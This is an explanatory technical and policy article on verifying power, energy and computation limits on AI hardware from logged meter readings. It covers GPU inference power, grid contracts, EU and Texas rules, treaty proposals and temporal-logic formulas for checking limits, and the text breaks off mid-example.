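# Verifying compute or power limits on AI systems from logged measurements

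## What does it mean to verify a limit from a log?

Verifying a limit on an AI system from logged measurements means using time-stamped meter readings to work out whether the party running the system stayed under a stated ceiling on power, energy or computation. The ceiling might be the capacity of a grid connection, an energy budget a company sets itself, or a cap on a developer's computation, which some proposals for governing AI would impose. Much of the hardware in question runs inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests rather than training one. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that inference takes more than 90% of the energy, but the estimate dates from 2019, before today's chatbots.

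JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", with a note that measurement uncertainty should be considered where it applies. The term has a similar meaning in arms control, where a panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) described it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. Under either definition, verification needs a requirement stated clearly enough to test and evidence that bears on it.

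### Power, energy and operations

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electrical energy, measured in watts (joules per second). Energy is power accumulated over time, $E = \int P(t)\,dt$, and is measured in joules or kilowatt-hours (1 kWh is 3.6 million joules). Computation is measured by the number of arithmetic operations (roughly, additions and multiplications), and its rate in operations per second.

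A limit on one of these quantities limits the others only loosely or not at all. For example, a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, cannot use more than 8.4 kWh in a day if its power is held to 350 W. But a daily limit of 8.4 kWh leaves peak power limited only by the hardware, since the GPU could run at 700 W for twelve hours and be switched off for the other twelve.

Computation is harder, because the link to power runs through a quantity that no power meter reads. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a chip as

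$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t),$$

where $F$ is the rate of operations, $r$ the energy per operation and $P_0$ the overhead that the machine draws whatever it computes. The same $P$ can come from many cheap operations or from few expensive ones. To see how far $r$ can move, they ran a matrix multiplication on one Nvidia A100 GPU in 60 variants, changing the number format, the values of the inputs and the place in memory where the inputs sat. The cheapest variant, 8-bit integers that were all zero, cost 0.786 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The dearest, 32-bit numbers with values chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible, cost 19.5. So one joule pays for about 1.3 trillion operations in the first case and about 51 billion in the second. Number format accounts for most of this, a factor of 13.5, and input values for a factor of just under two.

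Knowing that a chip ran at full speed doesn't help much in working out how many operations it performed, because its peak rate depends on the number format. The A100's published peak is 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit. Even analogue measurements don't translate easily into operations per second, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges.

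### What a language model draws while it serves requests

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model's weights. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as drawing high power and finishing quickly, and decode as drawing less power over many sequential steps.

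The reason is the traffic between the chip and its memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal et al., 2026) puts the balance point of Nvidia's H200 GPU at about 206 operations per byte fetched. A program that does less arithmetic per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time. Decoding for a single request does about one useful operation per byte. Prefill applies each fetched weight to every token of the prompt at once, in large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy.

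Published figures for the power drawn during prefill and decode vary widely. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives 80–90% of a GPU's rated power for prefill and 40–60% for decode. Ma and colleagues measured decode at 147–292 W on a 700 W H200, at most 42% of the rating, over a wide range of settings. But their models were small (about 4 billion parameters), and their serving software left the GPU idle between steps. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 350 W on a 400 W A100 running a 32-billion-parameter model for one request at a time, which must have been nearly all decode. It seems safe to assume that prefill draws more power than decode for a given model on a given machine, but not that each phase has a fixed wattage. Inferring the phase from a single power reading will therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.

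Serving software usually batches requests, running many through the model together and adding a new one whenever there is room, so one user's prefill overlaps with the decode of others. Power then follows the number of requests in progress. Wilkins and colleagues recorded a power trace from an H100 GPU that received one request every four seconds on average. Each sharp rise in the trace coincides with a request arriving, each plateau with requests decoding together, and each drop with a request finishing.

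Batching also makes power a weaker indicator of useful output. Wang and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256 across six models and three types of GPU. Mean power rose by about half, from 373 to 573 W, while the energy per generated token fell about 45-fold. Once a GPU reaches its power limit, further requests make everyone wait longer but barely change the power draw, so a server at its limit may have a short queue or a very long one.

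Under a steady load, the power trace repeats a pattern each time the batch turns over, because requests that started together tend to finish together and their replacements arrive together with new prompts to process. The pattern repeats every 2.5 to about 26 seconds, depending on the model and the hardware. The table gives levels from Wang and colleagues; the last two columns are for a 14-billion-parameter model on four GPUs with 32 requests in progress.

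| GPU | Power limit | Idle, model loaded | Four GPUs serving | Batch turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 73 W | about 1.15 kW, with spikes of about 400 W | 5.3 s |
| H100 | 700 W | 126 W | about 1.75 kW | 2.8 s |
| H200 | 700 W | 121 W | about 1.70 kW | 2.5 s |

(Even the idle figures depend on the host. An H100 in another machine, with its clock speed locked, idled at 78 W.)

Power falls back to these idle levels between batches when traffic is irregular, but not during continuous serving. Irregular traffic changed the power trace more than anything else Wang and colleagues varied. They replayed two stretches of recorded user traffic on a pair of H200s running the same model. When requests arrived steadily, both GPUs stayed near their power limit throughout the run, apart from brief dips. Bursty arrivals made the pair's power switch repeatedly between about 280 W and about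 1.1 kW. The 99th percentile of one-second power changes was 738 watts per second, compared with 35 for steady arrivals.

A meter at the site entrance misses much of the variation in power that a meter on one server would record. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a hall of 240 servers and found that the standard deviation of power, as a fraction of the mean, fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site. They assumed that the servers receive largely independent requests. The smoothing is weaker if bursts of requests hit many servers at once.

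### The operator, the verifier and the power log

The operator runs the hardware and must keep within the limit, and the verifier uses that record to find out whether the operator did. They may be a tenant and a landlord, a company and a regulator, or two states. What each party controls matters for the evidence. In the setting that Kimpson and colleagues analyse, the operator chooses the workload, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle states, while the verifier has only a trusted meter outside the chip.

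The power log that passes between them is a time-stamped series of power or energy readings from one or more meters. The serving logs of Wang and colleagues record each GPU's power, cumulative energy, clock speeds and temperature every 100 milliseconds, which produces 12,000 rows per GPU in twenty minutes.

Verifying a limit is often confused with enforcing it or reporting consumption. Enforcing a limit means acting on the machine while it runs, as a power cap does by slowing the chip when its draw would exceed the cap. Reporting means publishing what the machine consumed. Niu and colleagues label every power sample as prefill or decode and add up the samples to get the joules each phase used. Such figures can be accurate even when there is no limit. Verification means checking the logged measurements against the limit afterwards. None of the three can replace another. For example, when Ma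 and colleagues raised the cap on their H200 from 280 W to 700 W, single-request decode drew between 150 and 215 W throughout, so the cap setting did not show how much power the GPU drew.

### Compliant, in breach, undecided

A log is a finite set of imperfect readings of something that varies continuously. Even the 100-millisecond rows just mentioned are smoothed averages, which flatten peaks shorter than a second. Many different histories of power could have produced the same log, so a verdict should consider all of them. The operator is compliant if every history that fits the log stays within the limit, and in breach if every one exceeds it. If some stay within the limit and others exceed it, the log is inconclusive.

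Computer science has a formal counterpart to this third verdict. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on checking running systems against rules, defines a monitor that returns "true" only when the observations so far establish that the rule holds, "false" only when they establish that it fails, and "?" otherwise. Some of the monitor's uncertainty arises because the run is not over yet. When a verifier checks last month's log, the run is over, so the uncertainty comes from the readings and from what the verifier does not know about the machine.

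A checker needs the third verdict, even though a regulator would like a definite answer. When a log is consistent with the operator having either kept or broken the limit, a checker with only two verdicts will either accuse operators who kept it or clear operators who broke it. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) calls the second error a silent false all-clear when evidence is missing and the monitor treats its evidence as intact. The paper considers this worse than an ordinary missed detection because whoever receives the verdict cannot tell it from the verdict on a clean system.

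Suppose a rule forbids a pair of H200s from ever drawing more than 1,000 W, and the log has one reading every ten seconds, each accurate to within 30 W. A reading of 1,050 W means a true draw of at least 1,020 W, so a single such reading establishes a breach. A reading of 985 W means a true draw between 955 and 1,015 W, which could be on either side of the limit. If every reading is 940 W or less, the pair was within the limit at those instants. But at the ramp rates of the bursty replay, it could climb from idle to 1,000 W in about a second and be back down before the next reading. The log is therefore consistent with no breaches or with hundreds, and the verdict is still undecided.

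When a rule bans ever exceeding a level, it is easy to show a violation from a log but hard to show compliance, because the level could have been exceeded between readings. Compliance with a limit on total energy is easier to verify. A meter that keeps a running total leaves no gaps, so the difference between its readings at the start and end of the period shows whether the limit was kept, up to the meter's error.

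Even a perfectly accurate energy meter may not be enough to verify a limit on computation, because the energy used per operation varies. Suppose the limit is $10^{18}$ operations and the log records exactly one kilowatt-hour. At the A100's two extremes of energy per operation, that energy corresponds to about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, well under the limit, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, well over it. Reading the meter more often would not help, because the verifier would need to know something about the work the chip was doing.

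Whoever writes the rule should decide what follows from an undecided verdict. If nothing follows, an operator with something to hide does best to keep a poor log. If the rule treats the verdict as a breach, it penalizes honest operators for defects in their meters. The United Nations panel saw a related difficulty in arms control, where some attempts to violate an obligation "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit".

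### What every check depends on

A firm verdict requires a precise condition, a meter, a sampling scheme, an error bound and a trustworthy record. The condition comes first because the other four depend on it. "No more than 1,000 W" could apply at every instant or to the average over fifteen minutes. A pair of GPUs that spends half its time at 280 W and half at 1,100 W averages 690 W, so it meets the average limit but repeatedly exceeds the instantaneous one. The meter has to cover the equipment that the condition names. Niu and colleagues found that GPUs typically account for over 60% of a server's energy, so a meter that reads only the GPUs misses a good deal of the server's consumption.

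The sampling scheme determines how much can happen unseen between two rows of the log, and the error bound determines whether a reading of 985 W shows that power was under 1,000 W. Without a stated bound, the reading supports no verdict, not even a useful "undecided", because nobody can say which power histories it fits. Verification also assumes that the rows are the ones the meter produced. If the operator can delete the single row at 1,050 W and close up the gap, the only proof of the breach is gone, even though the remaining readings are accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

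## Which limits exist or have been proposed, and what evidence does each require?

Almost all binding limits on AI hardware today restrict the power a site may draw from the grid. Energy rules mostly require operators to publish figures rather than to limit consumption. The main AI laws that mention computation count the operations used in training a model but not in inference. Legal caps on computation exist only in proposals for international agreements.

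| Who sets it | Quantity and period | Place of measurement | Cap or disclosure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility or grid operator, by contract | Megawatts, averaged over an interval or at every moment | Grid connection | Cap | Interval readings, or a much finer record for a moment-by-moment cap |
| Texas, in grid emergencies | Megawatts, while the order lasts | In practice, the grid connection | Temporary cap | Time of the order, readings before and during it |
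| EU, data-centre reporting | Kilowatt-hours per year | Power supply to the IT equipment | Disclosure | Annual totals |
| Germany, data-centre efficiency | Ratio of site energy to IT energy, per year | Site entrance and IT supply | Cap on the ratio | Two annual totals |
| EU AI Act, energy | Energy consumption of a model | Not specified | Disclosure | An estimate is enough |
| EU AI Act, computation | Operations over all of a model's training | No meter | Threshold that triggers duties | The developer's count |
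| AI providers, for their customers | Requests or tokens per minute or day | Provider's own systems | Cap | Usage records |
| Proposed treaties | Operations in total or per second | All AI chips covered | Cap | Chip inventory, declared workloads, inspections |

### Contracts for grid power

A large customer's contract with its utility normally states the most power the customer may draw, called the contracted maximum demand. Utilities usually measure demand as average power over fixed intervals of 15, 30 or 60 minutes, using a meter at the grid connection. This limit is among the easiest to verify. The verifier takes the energy used in each interval from the meter's running total (its energy counter), divides it by the interval's length and compares the result with the contracted maximum.

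A stricter kind of contract is being introduced for data centres built next to power plants in the region served by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for much of the US mid-Atlantic and Midwest. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to offer these sites a service called contract demand. As JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains, the firm version lets a customer reserve a fixed number of megawatts for at least a year. The customer pays for the full amount even if it uses less. It may not withdraw more, and owes a penalty rate if it does. FERC settled certain rates and terms in June 2026, according to an August filing by the PJM Transmission Owners (2026).

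In a brief to the commission, PJM (2026) gave the example of a 900 MW load beside a 500 MW generator. If the generator dedicates its whole output to the load, the site must reserve firm service for the other 400 MW. It can cover the remaining 500 MW with a non-firm service that backs up the generator and that PJM may curtail. PJM wants its planning studies to allow for unscheduled withdrawals "even if inadvertent or limited in duration", because unplanned load could damage equipment or start cascading outages.

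Whether a brief surge counts as a breach depends on the averaging window. Suppose PJM has suspended the non-firm service, and the site is drawing 360 MW from the grid when its generator trips. The site draws 860 MW for three minutes, then sheds the extra load and returns to 360 MW. Its average for the hour is 385 MW, within the 400 MW limit, but its average for the quarter-hour containing the surge is 460 MW. A verifier who had only hourly averages would therefore miss the kind of event that worries PJM.

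PJM's brief also provides for disqualifying a customer after its first failure to shed load as instructed, or after its control equipment malfunctions twice. Applying these penalties requires a log that records when the instruction arrived and has readings close enough together to show how fast the withdrawal fell. PJM proposed to start the new services on 1 June 2029.

### Duties to curtail

FERC describes curtailment as a temporary reduction in the production or use of electricity that helps balance supply and demand. Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, makes curtailment a legal duty for many data centres. It covers customers that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. Their utilities must be able to curtail them during "firm load shed", when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, orders cuts to keep the grid from failing. The Act exempts critical industrial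 loads and critical gas facilities.

Sites that request a new or expanded connection and would exceed 75 MW must also disclose any backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. The state's utility commission may lower the 75 MW threshold. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its other market services, it can direct utilities to make these sites either run the generators or cut their demand. Utility Dive reported when the governor signed the law that Texas paired the mandatory cuts with a voluntary programme for loads of 75 MW or more. ERCOT buys reductions from these loads competitively and gives at least 24 hours' notice. A participant then keeps its demand down until the emergency ends or its load can safely return.

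None of these duties includes a figure to compare with a log, because the Act does not state how far or how quickly a site must cut its load, or over what interval a meter should average. Those details have to come from the commission's rules and the protocols that utilities develop. Reductions under the voluntary programme are also measured against what a site would have drawn without the order, which no meter records. The Act bars customers who already curtail in response to wholesale prices, presumably so that ERCOT does not pay for cuts they would have made anyway.

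The option to run generators instead of curtailing also limits what a verifier can learn about AI from the log. A site that switches to diesel produces the same drop at the grid connection as a site that shuts down its servers. The grid operator has no reason to care about the difference, but a verifier of computation does, because the GPUs at the site using diesel may still be running at full power.

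Texas is also reconsidering the intervals it uses to allocate transmission costs. Its current method, four coincident peak, is based on demand during the grid's peak interval in each of four summer months. A customer that predicts those intervals correctly can cut its bill by reducing load very briefly. A limit checked only at predictable times would have the same weakness as this charge. The Act told the commission to evaluate alternatives, including demand over daily intervals of different lengths.

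Federal rules for large loads are still unsettled. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules or propose changes. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, report that the orders define a large load as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts. The Energy Department's 2025 proposal used a 20 MW threshold. Operators other than PJM must also work out how to measure the power drawn by sites that share a connection with a generator, and which operating limits apply to those sites. The orders encourage new services for loads willing to reduce their use, but FERC left the terms of retail sales to the states, which have traditionally overseen data centres' power contracts.

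PJM's separate plan for large loads included curtailing those that brought no matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that the curtailment rule intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). By mid-November, five operators had submitted reforms in response to the June orders (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). The new measurement rules are still proposals, since interested parties have until 15 December to respond under the timetable given by RMI, an energy research group.

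### Energy reporting in the European Union

The EU's data-centre scheme, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, requires disclosure but doesn't limit consumption. It applies to data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW. Operators report once a year on energy, water, waste heat and renewable supply (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024, *AI, Climate, and Regulation*). They measure the energy their IT equipment uses at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed unit that feeds the servers. If a site has none, they measure at the power distribution unit further along, or at another point they specify.

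Metering the servers directly would have been more accurate, but in a study for the European Commission, experts judged it impractical because companies that rent out data-centre space have no access to their tenants' equipment. The chosen meter could be used to verify an annual cap on a hall's IT energy if the EU adopted one. But its reading combines inference with training, storage and any other work in the hall, so it could be used to verify a cap on inference only if the hall did nothing else.

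Germany sets limits on ratios rather than amounts. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Act, as Ebert and colleagues describe it, a data centre must reach a power usage effectiveness between 1.5 and 1.2, depending on its age. Power usage effectiveness is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At 1.2, a site may use 120 GWh to supply 100 GWh to its servers, or 1,200 GWh to supply 1,000 GWh. Annual totals from two energy counters are enough to check the ratio. An operator can lower its ratio by running servers needlessly, because fixed overheads then make up a smaller share of the total.

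The EU AI Act's documentation rules apply to AI models rather than data centers. They require providers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation. Legal analysts take this to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). Because an estimate is enough, a provider can comply without keeping a power log.

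The Act's energy rules are weakest on inference. Ebert and colleagues considered inference energy unaddressed and proposed an interpretation of the Act that would cover it. A voluntary code calls for providers to report the energy used in training and a benchmarked amount of computation used in inference. The benchmark figure describes a test, so it can't show how much energy or computation a deployed service used over a month. Tanner and colleagues conclude that technology companies face few, if any, requirements to disclose energy use in a consistent, comparable and verifiable form.

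### Thresholds for training computation

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is still in force. The Act presumes that models above it pose systemic risk and places additional obligations on their providers. Developers may exceed either threshold if they accept the duties that follow, so neither is a cap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither instrument addresses inference.

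Checking these thresholds requires a count of the operations used in a model's entire training, which may take months and involve thousands of chips. Developers can calculate the count from the model's design and the amount of data, or estimate it from chip-hours. A power log is a poor substitute because the energy used per operation varies widely. Based on the range Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100, $10^{25}$ operations, the EU threshold, could take anywhere from about 2.2 to 54 GWh. A log showing 10 GWh could therefore come from a model above or below the threshold.

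Because the threshold counts only training, a developer can also get around it by training a smaller model that uses more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing among them. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs $10^{26}$ training operations when the model answers in one pass may need only $10^{24}$ if the model uses more computation at inference, and that would fall below the EU threshold.

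### Proposals for international agreements

Treaty proposals go further than the existing laws because they would forbid some computation outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and notes that a threshold can apply to total operations or to operations per second.

A cap on a facility's operations per second requires different evidence from a cap on its total operations. An inspector can check the first by counting the facility's chips and multiplying by their highest peak rate. This gives an upper bound without any log, as long as nobody adds chips after the count. Total operations depend on how the chips were used over time, so a verifier needs a history of that use to check the second. Five of the eight proposals include reporting of compute usage.

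Power monitoring also appears in five of the eight, but Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a way to find hidden data centres. For this, the verifier only has to notice that a building draws far more power than its declared purpose explains. This gets harder as the threshold falls, since satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) but may miss smaller ones. For declared facilities, they envisage power and network measurements taken outside the chip, alongside cameras, inspectors and reruns of declared workloads.

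Under their regime, if verification can't provide assurance about what some hardware is doing, the operator must switch it off and the verifier must continuously confirm that it stays off. This amounts to a power limit of zero, which a power log is unusually well suited to check. An A100 with a model loaded draws about 73 W even when idle, so a meter covering the chip's whole supply should easily distinguish "off" from "idle". Variation in energy per operation doesn't matter, because a chip without power performs no operations.

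Caps above zero are much harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how one state could check that another's training runs stay below an agreed total. They assume the government being checked is well resourced and trying to cheat, and expect that it would then be difficult to identify a chip's workload from its power consumption. Temporary access to the code might make this feasible by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples to compare with the power readings. They also describe compute accounting, in which a data centre's operators declare what its chips did and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

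Small sites may need monitoring too. Scher and Thiergart point out that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large training run together. They focus on training before a model's release, but accept that future agreements may need to cover inference.

### Limits on inference

AI providers already limit how much inference their customers can run. OpenAI, for example, limits the requests and tokens each customer organisation may use per minute and per day, with separate limits for each model. The provider's usage records show whether a customer stayed within these limits. The limits restrict computation only loosely, because a token takes more computation on a larger model or after a longer prompt. If a government wanted to limit the provider itself, the records would come from the company being checked.

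Ansari's September 2026 paper assesses what a government could use instead. It rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rates fifteen as currently deployable, including the token accounting that providers already use for billing. The only one it rates as speculative is monitoring power and cost during inference, whether for a single request, an account or a whole deployment.

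Ansari bases the rating on what providers offer. None of the four providers examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) gives customers an energy figure for each request, and their prices do not separate energy from infrastructure costs. Ansari also finds no academic or commercial groundwork for using such figures to govern AI rather than to bill for it. Ansari rates the mechanism inadequate against every type of adversary it applies to.

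The rating seems too pessimistic, partly on Ansari's own evidence. According to the same entry, data centres have power meters, GPUs report their power, and providers withhold the readings only as a product decision. The taxonomy rates logging which parts of a model each request activates two steps higher, as "near-term", because the data already exist inside the provider's systems and only need to be exposed and aggregated. Power data are at least as available. Serving logs like those of Wang and colleagues already contain them, and Google has published a method for measuring the environmental impact of inference on its Gemini models, as Tanner and colleagues note.

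A better argument for caution is that requests share hardware. When a GPU serves thirty requests together, its meter records one figure for all thirty. Someone has to choose a rule for dividing the energy, and different rules produce different per-request figures from the same log. "Speculative" may therefore be fair for a legal cap on the energy of a single request. But it is too harsh for a cap on a whole deployment, at least if the deployment has its own hardware, because the verifier can then add up the meter readings without dividing them among requests.

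Ansari expects the EU's data-centre reporting rules to require inference-level energy monitoring in the near term, and suggests that the rating could rise to "near-term" within two years if regulators press for it. The scheme Ebert and colleagues describe gives little reason to expect this, because an operator can satisfy it with an annual total from the uninterruptible power supply, which contains no information about individual requests.

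## How is a limit written as a condition that a program can check?

A limit stated in ordinary language is usually ambiguous. For example, "no more than 9 kW averaged over 15 minutes" does not specify when the 15 minutes begin, and the same server can pass or fail depending on that choice. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things may change over time, removes such ambiguity by giving exact rules for deciding whether a record satisfies a formula. Two of these languages suit power limits. Metric temporal logic (MTL) puts time bounds on true-or-false statements, such as "a curtailment order has arrived". Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and colleagues introduced, builds such statements from measured quantities such as power.

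The examples below use an imaginary server with eight GPUs, whose hardware cannot draw more than 12 kW. Its operator has accepted three limits: 10 kW at any moment, 9 kW averaged over 15 minutes, and 8 kWh in each clock hour (from 2:00 to 3:00, say). Each limit rules out a pattern of use that the other two allow. A steady 8.5 kW meets both power limits but breaks the energy limit, because it uses 8.5 kWh in an hour. A server that draws 10 kW for 48 minutes and then switches off uses exactly 8 kWh and never exceeds 10 kW, but it breaks the 15-minute limit. A one-minute spike to 12 kW, in an hour otherwise spent at 7.5 kW, breaks only the limit on peak power.

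### Signals, threshold tests and time

A signal is a quantity that has a value at every moment, such as the server's power $P(t)$ in kilowatts. In a log, it is a list of readings. A threshold test, such as $P \le 10$, compares the signal with a constant and is either true or false at each moment. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes every test in the form $\mu(\xi(t)) \ge c$, where $\xi(t)$ is the list of all signal values at time $t$ and $\mu$ is any function of them. In this form, $P \le 10$ becomes $10 - P \ge 0$.

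Formulas combine threshold tests with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "implies" ($\to$) and two operators for time:

- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "always", is true at time $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "eventually", is true at time $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at one or more moments from $t+a$ to $t+b$.

G stands for "globally" and F for "finally". The program measures the interval from the time at which it evaluates the formula, which matters when one operator is nested inside another.

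The formal grammar needs only one time operator, "until". The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\psi$ is true if $\psi$ becomes true at some moment in the interval $I$ and $\varphi$ is true at every moment before that. "Eventually $\varphi$" is short for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is short for "not eventually not $\varphi$".

### How a program evaluates a formula

A program works from the inside of the formula outwards. It applies the threshold test to every reading and then the time operators to the results. Take $\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}(P \le 10)$, which requires this reading and the next two to be no higher than 10 kW, and a log with one reading per minute:

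| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (kW) | 8.9 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| $P \le 10$ | true | true | false | true | true | true |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}(P \le 10)$ | false | false | false | true | undecided | undecided |

The entry for minute 4 depends on a reading from minute 6, which does not exist yet. A formula's horizon is how far ahead a program must look to evaluate it. Horizons add up when operators nest, so $\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\varphi$ needs readings up to 70 steps ahead.

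The program can check each entry without rereading the log. In *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026) give each operator a queue of provisional answers. Every new reading adds a "maybe" to the queue. Under "always", a failed test changes every "maybe" whose interval includes the new reading to false, while a passed test settles only the oldest entry, whose interval has just closed. Under "eventually", a passed test changes every "maybe" whose interval includes the new reading to true, while a failed test settles only the oldest entry.

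Their design for a checking circuit occupies 0.55 square millimetres of silicon and handles 1.25 billion observations per second. Such a circuit, or ordinary software, can easily check GPU logs with ten rows per second. The circuit's intervals stop at 256 steps, which is less than 26 seconds of such a log, so hour-long windows would need longer queues. The arithmetic is therefore easy, and the difficulty in verifying a limit is in the readings and the choice of formula.

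### Six kinds of limit

The table writes out six limits, using the example server's numbers where it has them. $T$ is the end of the log.

| Limit | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cap | Power never exceeds 10 kW | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(P \le 10)$ |
| Average cap | The average over 15 minutes never exceeds 9 kW | $\mathbf{G}_{[15\,\mathrm{min},\,T]}\,(A \le 9)$ |
| Energy budget | The energy used since the hour began never exceeds 8 kWh | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(B \le 8)$ |
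| Cap on the rate of change | Power never changes by more than 1 kW in one second | $\mathbf{G}_{[1\,\mathrm{s},\,T]}\,(\lvert D \rvert \le 1)$ |
| Curtailment order | Within $d$ seconds of an order, power falls below $c$ and stays there for $h$ seconds | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(s \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,h]}\,(P < c))$ |
| Total time above a cap | In any hour, power exceeds 10 kW for at most 60 seconds altogether | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,T-3599]}\,\mathbf{C}^{3540}_{[0,3599]}\,(P \le 10)$ |

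The peak cap needs only the raw signal. The program calculates the signals $A$, $B$ and $D$ from $P$, and $\mathbf{C}$ is an extra operator that adds up time.

In the curtailment condition, $s$ is true at the moment an order arrives. Within $d$ seconds of the order, a period of $h$ seconds must begin in which power stays below $c$. This period starts when the server complies. If $d$ is 60 and $h$ is 3,600, a server that reduces its power below $c$ after 10 seconds may raise it again 3,610 seconds after the order.

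A grid operator might want the stricter formula $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(s \to \mathbf{G}_{[d,\,d+h]}\,(P < c))$, which requires every server to stay below $c$ until 3,660 seconds after the order, no matter how early its power dropped. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "curtail within a minute, for an hour". Nobody can write Texas's curtailment duty in either form yet, because the law doesn't specify $c$ or $d$.

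A formula that begins with "always" becomes false at the first breach and stays false whatever the operator does afterwards. It can show that a breach occurred, but not how many did. Some penalties depend on that number, such as PJM's for a second equipment malfunction, so a checker for such a rule has to record each breach and then restart the check.

### Why averages and budgets need a running total

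A threshold test uses only the signal values at one moment, so it can't check a limit on the average of the past fifteen minutes. The operators "always" and "eventually" don't help, because they combine true-or-false answers and never add up numbers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, makes the same point about a false-alarm rate over a rolling window. Rules over a time window that depend on such totals need a special encoding or a language that can calculate.

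The usual remedy is to do the calculation before evaluating the formula. The program computes the running integral of power, which is the energy used since the log began,

$$E(t) = \int_0^t P(u)\,du ,$$

or, for readings $\Delta t$ apart, $E_k = E_{k-1} + P_k\,\Delta t$. If the meter keeps an energy counter, the log already contains $E$ and the program can skip this step. Two subtractions then give the signals in the table:

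$$A(t) = \frac{E(t) - E(t-w)}{w}, \qquad B(t) = E(t) - E(t_0),$$

where $w$ is a quarter of an hour and $t_0$ is the start of the current clock hour. To the formula, $A$ and $B$ are signals like any other, and $A \le 9$ is an ordinary threshold test.

Another option is to put the addition into the logic itself. Nakajima's *Model Checking of Energy Consumption Behavior* (2015) expresses a bound on energy use over a duration in a temporal logic whose formulas can carry weights. Its "freeze quantifiers" store a value at one moment so that the formula can refer to it later, which in effect allows the subtraction above. But the method checks a model of a system at the design stage. For checking a log afterwards, a calculated column is simpler, and the other party can verify it with a spreadsheet.

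A limit on the rate of change also needs a calculated signal, $D(t) = (P(t) - P(t-\delta))/\delta$, and the rule has to state $\delta$. If a server's power draw rises by 1 kW in a tenth of a second and then holds steady, the highest calculated rate is 10 kW per second when $\delta$ is 0.1 seconds and 1 kW per second when $\delta$ is one second.

### Fixed and sliding windows

The average cap in the table applies at every moment, so its 15-minute window slides along the log. Utility meters mostly use fixed windows, for example from 2:00 to 2:15 and from 2:15 to 2:30. If $q$ is true only when a quarter-hour ends, the fixed version is $\mathbf{G}_{[15\,\mathrm{min},\,T]}\,(q \to A \le 9)$. This small change to the formula has a larger effect on what the cap permits, because the average is no longer checked over 15-minute periods that span two fixed windows.

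Suppose that from 2:00 the example server draws 8.2 kW for 7.5 minutes, 9.8 kW for 15 minutes and 8.2 kW for another 7.5 minutes. Each fixed window contains 7.5 minutes at each level, so both averages are

$$\frac{8.2 + 9.8}{2} = 9.0 \text{ kW},$$

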